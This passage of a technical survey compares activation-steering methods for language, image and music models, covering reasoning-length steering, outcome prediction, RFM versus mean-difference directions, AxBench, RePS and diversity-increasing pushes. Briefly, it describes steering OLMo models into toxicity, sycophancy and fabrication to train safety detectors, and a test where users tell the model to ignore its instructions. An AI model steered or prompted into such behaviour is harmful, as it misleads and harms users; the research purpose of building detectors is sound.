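Steering toward two attributes at once raised the Fréchet distance to between 0.57 and 0.93 and made the music match its text prompt less well, but the probes detected the target notes more often than with one direction. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues suspect that combining directions made the music less varied and therefore easier to classify. That would resemble the repeated dog pose, but they didn't measure variety directly.

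### Long answers and early warning signs

A program can add the same fixed vector many times while a model generates a long answer. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to spend less time checking its work. The vector came from 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt, often with a word such as "Wait". At each point, one network described the activation in words, and Vitenko wrote a second version of the description that replaced the predicted doubt with an ordinary continuation. Another network turned both descriptions back into activations. Vitenko then scaled each of the 35 differences to length one and averaged them.

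During generation, the program added this vector at every paragraph break after roughly the first 250 tokens of reasoning. Adding the vector shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points on 1,319 school mathematics questions.

The same direction did more harm on competition problems, where accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. It suppressed useful checks along with needless ones, and at full strength the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems. The original solution was also to a competition problem, so unfamiliar material can't fully explain the harm. A vector can keep its intended effect throughout an answer even when that effect is no longer useful.

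In June 2026, Fan and colleagues found that the first few tokens are a fairly good guide to the outcome of steering, which suggests that steering doesn't usually begin well and fail later. They had the model generate a few tokens with steering, then process the same tokens without it. Because the tokens are identical, any difference in activations comes from the added vector.

Fan and colleagues compare the activations at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6 in several layers. They measure how large the change is, how closely it follows the steering vector, and how it develops from token to token. They then use a set of decision trees to predict whether the full answer will be a miss, a success or a wreck.

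For mean-difference steering, the predictor's average F1 score over the three outcomes was about 0.80 on concepts seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. For vectors from linear probes, it was between 0.65 and 0.69 on new concepts. Wrecks were the easiest outcome to predict, and the predictor identified 87% to 93% of them. It often misclassified successes as misses, perhaps because weak expression of a concept is hard to distinguish from none.

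The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the predictor's feature importance. The direction of the change was more informative than its size, and changes from token to token contributed less. This suggests that many failures come from a poor match between vector, strength and prompt from the start. But the predictor used no data from after the sixth token, so its importance scores can't rule out later drift, and its errors could include failures that begin later in the answer.

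Fan and colleagues also used the predictor to choose the steering strength. It ranked candidate strengths from the first few tokens generated at each, and the model wrote full answers only for the most promising ones, up to 20 per prompt. This search achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength while generating about 11% as many tokens.

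## What comparisons of accuracy and diversity show

The kuvasz test compared two directions on one class. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) compared five directions on 512 concepts that Radhakrishnan and the other developers of RFM steering had already used. The concepts are fears, moods, experts, places that someone might love, and well-known people, with about a hundred of each.

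To find the directions, they took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked Llama-3.1-8B for its thoughts on each. In half the prompts, they first told the model to play a part, such as someone afraid of marriage. They computed a direction of length one at each layer from the activations of the two halves. They added these directions at nearly all layers while the model answered five questions, such as what the scariest thing in the world is.

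### Where to record the activations

Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which signal the start of the model's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Researchers must choose which token's activation to record. The earlier RFM work on these concepts used the closing marker at every layer.

Attention weights determine how much a token takes from each earlier token when a layer computes the token's new activation. At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues pick whichever of the four tokens puts the most weight on the added sentence in any prompt, because they assume this token carries most of the concept.

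The table gives the percentage of questions on which steering succeeded, averaged over the five classes of concept.

| Direction | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 78.2 |
| Mean difference | 49.4 | 24.3 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 74.4 |
| Top component of differences | 49.1 | 24.2 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 73.8 |
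| Logistic regression | 55.1 | 26.8 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 69.7 |
| Linear regression | 34.2 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 34.6 | 50.8 |

Switching from the closing marker to the tokens chosen by attention raised the mean difference's score by 32 points and RFM's by 29. RFM's lead over the mean difference was much smaller and depended on the token. It was 12 points at the opening marker, zero at the line break, and 4 points with attention. Nearly all of the 4-point lead came from the experts, where RFM scored 79% and the mean difference 61%. On fears, the mean difference was 3 points ahead.

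Learning a direction from labels doesn't help by itself, since with attention the mean difference also beat both kinds of regression. The top component of the differences did almost as well as the mean difference, although it had done badly in Im and Li's experiments. This is probably because Davarmanesh and colleagues don't subtract the mean difference before computing the top component. If the mean difference is long compared with the spread around it, the top component then points in almost the same direction.

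No single token was best for every class. With RFM, steering succeeded on 75% of the questions about fears with recordings from the opening marker and 10% with recordings from the closing marker. For moods, the rates were 73% and 99%. A researcher who records at only one token could therefore conclude that many concepts can't be steered, even though another token would have worked.

### Soft labels and layers

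Davarmanesh and colleagues' other main change was to the labels. Ordinary labels are 1 for every prompt with the instruction to play a role, even though the instruction may affect the activation strongly in one prompt and hardly at all in another. The researchers replaced the 1 with the chosen token's attention to the instruction in that prompt, and kept 0 for prompts without the instruction. These soft labels raised RFM from 78.2% to 94.8% and linear regression from 50.8% to 83.5%.

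They didn't give the mean difference soft labels, which it can't use as it stands. Its extension to graded labels, the covariance between the activation h and the label y, could use them:

Cov(h, y) = E[y]·(E[y·h]/E[y] − E[h])

The bracket is the attention-weighted average activation minus the plain average over all prompts. Davarmanesh and colleagues didn't test this version, so their 94.8% for RFM and 74.4% for the mean difference aren't a comparison of directions alone.

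The scoring also gives an advantage to methods that try more steering strengths, because it keeps only the best grade for each question. Soft-label RFM had ten strengths, compared with six for the ordinary labels. With the wider range, the ordinary labels still averaged about 78%, so the extra attempts don't explain the gain. However, their score for places fell from 78% to 73% in that test. Extra strengths can't lower a best grade unless the answers or grades themselves change, so scores for a single class apparently vary by several points from run to run.

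Soft labels were less reliable in larger models. In Llama-3.3-70B, they raised RFM's score from 75% to 83%, but in Llama-3.1-70B they lowered it from 83% to 73%. With three times as many prompts, RFM scored about the same with either kind of label in Llama-3.1-70B.

The choice of layers can't explain the differences in the table, because all five methods steered the same ones. To find out which layers matter, Davarmanesh and colleagues shuffled the attention weights 500 times and counted how often the real attention to the instruction was significantly higher than in the shuffled versions. On a sample of 25 concepts, steering the layers with the highest counts worked better than steering those with the lowest, but the smaller model did best with all layers steered.

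### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested more specific concepts, using 500 at each of two layers in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It computed each direction from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it.

The mean difference detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.940 for a linear probe and 0.938 for ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. These differences weren't statistically significant. A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough to detect most of these concepts.

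The methods differed much more in steering than in detection. On AxBench's steering scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, higher than every method that edits activations or retrains the model. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, the mean difference 0.239 and the probe 0.098. The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but its steering score was less than half as high. AxBench did not include RFM directions.

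The set-up may have lowered these scores, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the texts without it. The mean difference therefore also contains the difference in style between the two models. Xenos and colleagues got better results on AxBench by subtracting the average of many concepts instead of the average of the texts without the concept, perhaps partly because this cancels what the GPT-written texts have in common.

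Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. But they defined the strengths as multiples of the largest activation along each direction. Activations tend to vary little along probe directions, so this rule may have moved activations less for probes than for other methods.

### Vectors trained on the model's answers

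A fixed vector can do much better on AxBench if training adjusts it according to the answers it produces. In *RePS*, short for reference-free preference steering, the training examples are pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept (y_c) and one without it (y). Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, add the vector to the activations and compute

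g = (β/|y_c|)·log p(y_c) − (1/|y|)·log p(y)

where p is the probability of an answer under steering and |y| is its length in tokens. The weight β is at least 1, and it is larger when the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept unlikely. Training minimises log(1 + e^−g), which makes the answer with the concept more probable relative to the ordinary one. A matching term does the reverse when the program removes the vector's component from the activation, so the same vector can also suppress the concept.

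The table compares scores on AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues took the results for prompting and the mean difference from the original study.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Vector trained to make example answers likely | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
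| The same, as trained in the original study | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |

RePS vectors scored three times as high as the mean difference on average, and beat prompting in one of the four settings. RePS still adds the same vector at every token, so the mean difference's low scores aren't due to a limit of fixed vectors in general.

In the two middle rows, both studies trained an added vector to make example answers more probable, but the vector in the later study scored about 25 times as high. Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the steering strength at random during training and searched through 72 combinations of settings for each method. Such tuning can evidently matter more than the choice of method.

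In their study, they ran no such search for the mean difference and didn't recompute it from the new data. To train on preferences, they generated ordinary answers to the same instructions as the answers with the concept. The mean difference in the original benchmark was computed without matched pairs like these, and recomputing it from them might have raised its score.

In larger Gemma models, prompting still scored higher than RePS, by 1.49 to 1.23 at 12 billion parameters and 1.55 to 1.27 at 27 billion. Vectors did better when the task was to keep a concept out of the output and the user told the model to ignore its instructions. In that test, the RePS vector scored 0.73 in the largest model, compared with 0.28 for the best prompt.

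Later methods have outperformed prompting in some tests, as Jin and colleagues' flow-based method did on new concepts. But scores from different papers are hard to combine. For example, the plain mean difference scored 0.48 in Xenos and colleagues' tests of a Gemma model, higher than any of its four scores in the original benchmark.

### Benchmarks for the diffusion method

Wang and colleagues compared their full method, RFM steering with noise alignment, to two methods that use a classifier's gradient to change the picture at every step. Classifier guidance needs a classifier trained on noisy images. Training-free guidance uses an ordinary classifier trained on clean images, but must compute gradients through the diffusion model, which takes about 16 times as long as their method.

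For CIFAR-10, they also measured recall from 2,048 images per class, using the features of an image-recognition network called ConvNeXt-Tiny.

| Method | Accuracy | FID (lower is better) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM steering with noise alignment | 96.6% | 41.4 | 0.442 |
| Classifier guidance | 86.0% | 41.9 | 0.430 |
| Training-free guidance | 77.1% | 73.9 | 0.362 |

The full method did best on all three measures, so its accuracy didn't come from drawing the same few easy pictures repeatedly. But the table doesn't include the mean difference, so we can't tell from these scores whether a learned direction gives more variety than an average.

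RFM's lead over classifier guidance in recall is also small, and the two methods used different samplers. Classifier guidance added random noise at every step, while the RFM runs added none. Recall also depends partly on accuracy if it is computed class by class, because a picture of a frog generated when the target was an airplane doesn't cover any of the real airplanes. Training-free guidance could have low recall partly because it misses the target more often.

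On other tasks, the full method was again more accurate than training-free guidance. Its average accuracy over the four ImageNet classes was 75.8%, compared with 59.8%, and its FID was 98, compared with 165. On four bird species, three of them missing from the diffusion model's training data, its accuracy was 14.1%, compared with 2.2%.

Faces are an exception to the pattern of accuracy and image statistics improving together. When Wang and colleagues steered toward combinations of gender and age, accuracy rose from 75.2% with training-free guidance to 96.0%. But the logarithm of the kernel inception distance, a measure related to FID for which lower is also better, worsened from −3.9 to −2.0, so the steered faces as a set resembled the real photographs less. This measure combines realism and variety, so we can't tell which of them got worse.

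### Variety in steered text

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* gives evidence that stronger steering usually reduces variety in text. The researchers steered OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters toward toxicity, sycophancy, making things up, and contradicting a document they had been given. They did this to make training data for safety detectors, because well-trained models rarely produce such examples without steering.

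The comparison used four kinds of vector, each computed from 128 pairs of texts per behaviour: the mean difference at its natural length, the mean difference scaled to length one, the RFM direction, and the weights of a logistic regression. At each of ten steering strengths, the model answered 100 prompts, using up to 256 tokens per answer. One language model graded how clearly the answers showed the behaviour, and another graded their coherence.

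They measured variety within a text by how soon it starts to reuse words, and variety across texts by compression and the share of four-word sequences that were distinct. Text length tends to affect the last two measures, so they first cut the texts to a common length.

The reported correlations between strength and variety pool all four kinds of vector, so they don't show whether averaged vectors lose more variety than RFM directions do.

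The researchers then tested whether the lost variety matters. In a detector's training data, they replaced the real examples of bad behaviour with steered ones from the smaller model and kept the real examples of good behaviour. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on this mixture and measured its AUROC on real texts.

For three of the four behaviours, the detector trained on the best steered data beat the one trained on data made by prompting the model to misbehave. But this compares the best of 28 steered runs for each behaviour with a single prompted run. Only 29 of the 112 steered runs beat prompting, 19 of them on contradicting documents and none on toxicity.

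Runs that expressed the behaviour more strongly tended to produce less useful data. The correlation between strength of expression and the detector's AUROC was −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for contradicting documents. For a score that combined behaviour with coherence, the correlations were 0.38 and −0.05. Adding the share of distinct four-word sequences to the score raised them to 0.43 and 0.27. This suggests that diversity helps a little, but each correlation comes from only 28 runs, and the researchers didn't vary diversity on its own.

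### Steering to increase variety

Steering doesn't have to reduce variety. Applying the same push to every run leaves the differences between runs inside the network unchanged, but giving each run its own push can increase them. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) use separate pushes to increase these differences when a language model writes several answers to the same prompt in parallel.

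At every token, the program collects the activations h₁, …, h_N of the N answers at one layer and computes a push vᵢ for each. All pushes have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Sets of vectors with these properties form what mathematicians call a Stiefel manifold, which gives the method its name. Among these sets, the program looks for one that makes

det[(H + V)ᵀ(H + V)]

large, where the activations are the columns of H and the pushes are the columns of V. This determinant is the squared volume of the box spanned by the steered activations, and it is zero if any two of them are identical.

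For example, suppose two answers have the same activation h, of length one, and the pushes v₁ and v₂ also have length one and are at right angles to h and to each other. Steering then lowers the cosine between the two activations from 1 to 1/2. Zhu and colleagues' stronger setting produces pushes of this length when the two activations are identical.

Finding the best pushes exactly at every token would take too long, so the program starts from random directions at right angles to all the activations and takes one step, using a formula to set its size. In tests, this came within about 2% of the full optimisation in about 3% of the time.

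In one experiment, small models wrote 20 tests for a computer program, and coverage was the share of the program's lines that at least one test ran. With Qwen3-1.7B at a sampling temperature of 1 (which controls how randomly the model picks each token), steering raised coverage from 60% to 91%. But it also raised the share of tests that ran without errors from 12% to 42%, so variety alone may not explain the gain. A closer measure of variety is the coverage added by going from one test to all 20, which was 9 points with steering and 3 without it. In a Gemma model, steering raised coverage from 5% to 35%, although the share of tests with valid syntax fell from 90% to 80%.

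In another experiment, models proposed scientific ideas and GPT-4.1-mini rated the number and variety of ideas from 0 to 10. At a temperature of 0.2, steering raised Qwen2.5-3B's rating from 2.7 to 5.1. Raising the temperature to 1 without steering gave 5.4, and adding steering at that temperature gave 5.8. Steering therefore helped more at the lower temperature, where sampling is less random.

These pushes aren't designed to steer toward any concept. A program could add both a shared vector for a dog breed and a separate push for each picture, but Zhu and colleagues tested only the separate pushes, and only in language models.

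### Comparing directions on equal terms

To compare an averaged direction with a learned one, we should compute both from the same examples, using activations from the same layers and tokens. Testing at only one token isn't enough, because RFM's lead over the mean difference ranged from zero to 12 points depending on which token Davarmanesh and colleagues used. Trying several tokens and reporting all the results would show whether a lead is stable. Both methods should also get any extra information, such as soft labels or matched answers.

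Each direction also needs the same number of attempts at finding a good strength. The strength should be chosen on separate data, from a range wide enough to include the best value for that direction. Hsu and colleagues let the strength vary with the activation and found that the rule for setting it can matter more than the direction. In image experiments, researchers should also tune the amplification and the range of noise levels for each direction.

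One accuracy score per method isn't enough to compare methods, because stronger steering can raise accuracy while damaging the output, as it did in the MusicRFM experiments. Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by comparing directions at strengths that had equal side effects on neutral text. Another option is to plot accuracy against damage over the whole range of strengths.

It makes sense to compare the methods' diversity at equal target accuracy, using only outputs that hit the target and the same number from each method. RFM hit the target about five times as often in the kuvasz test, and a larger set of hits can cover more poses even if both methods are equally varied. The experimenter could generate more pictures with the mean difference until it has as many hits as RFM. If no strength raises the mean difference's accuracy to RFM's 30%, the experimenter could still compare poses by weakening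 the RFM push until the two accuracies match.
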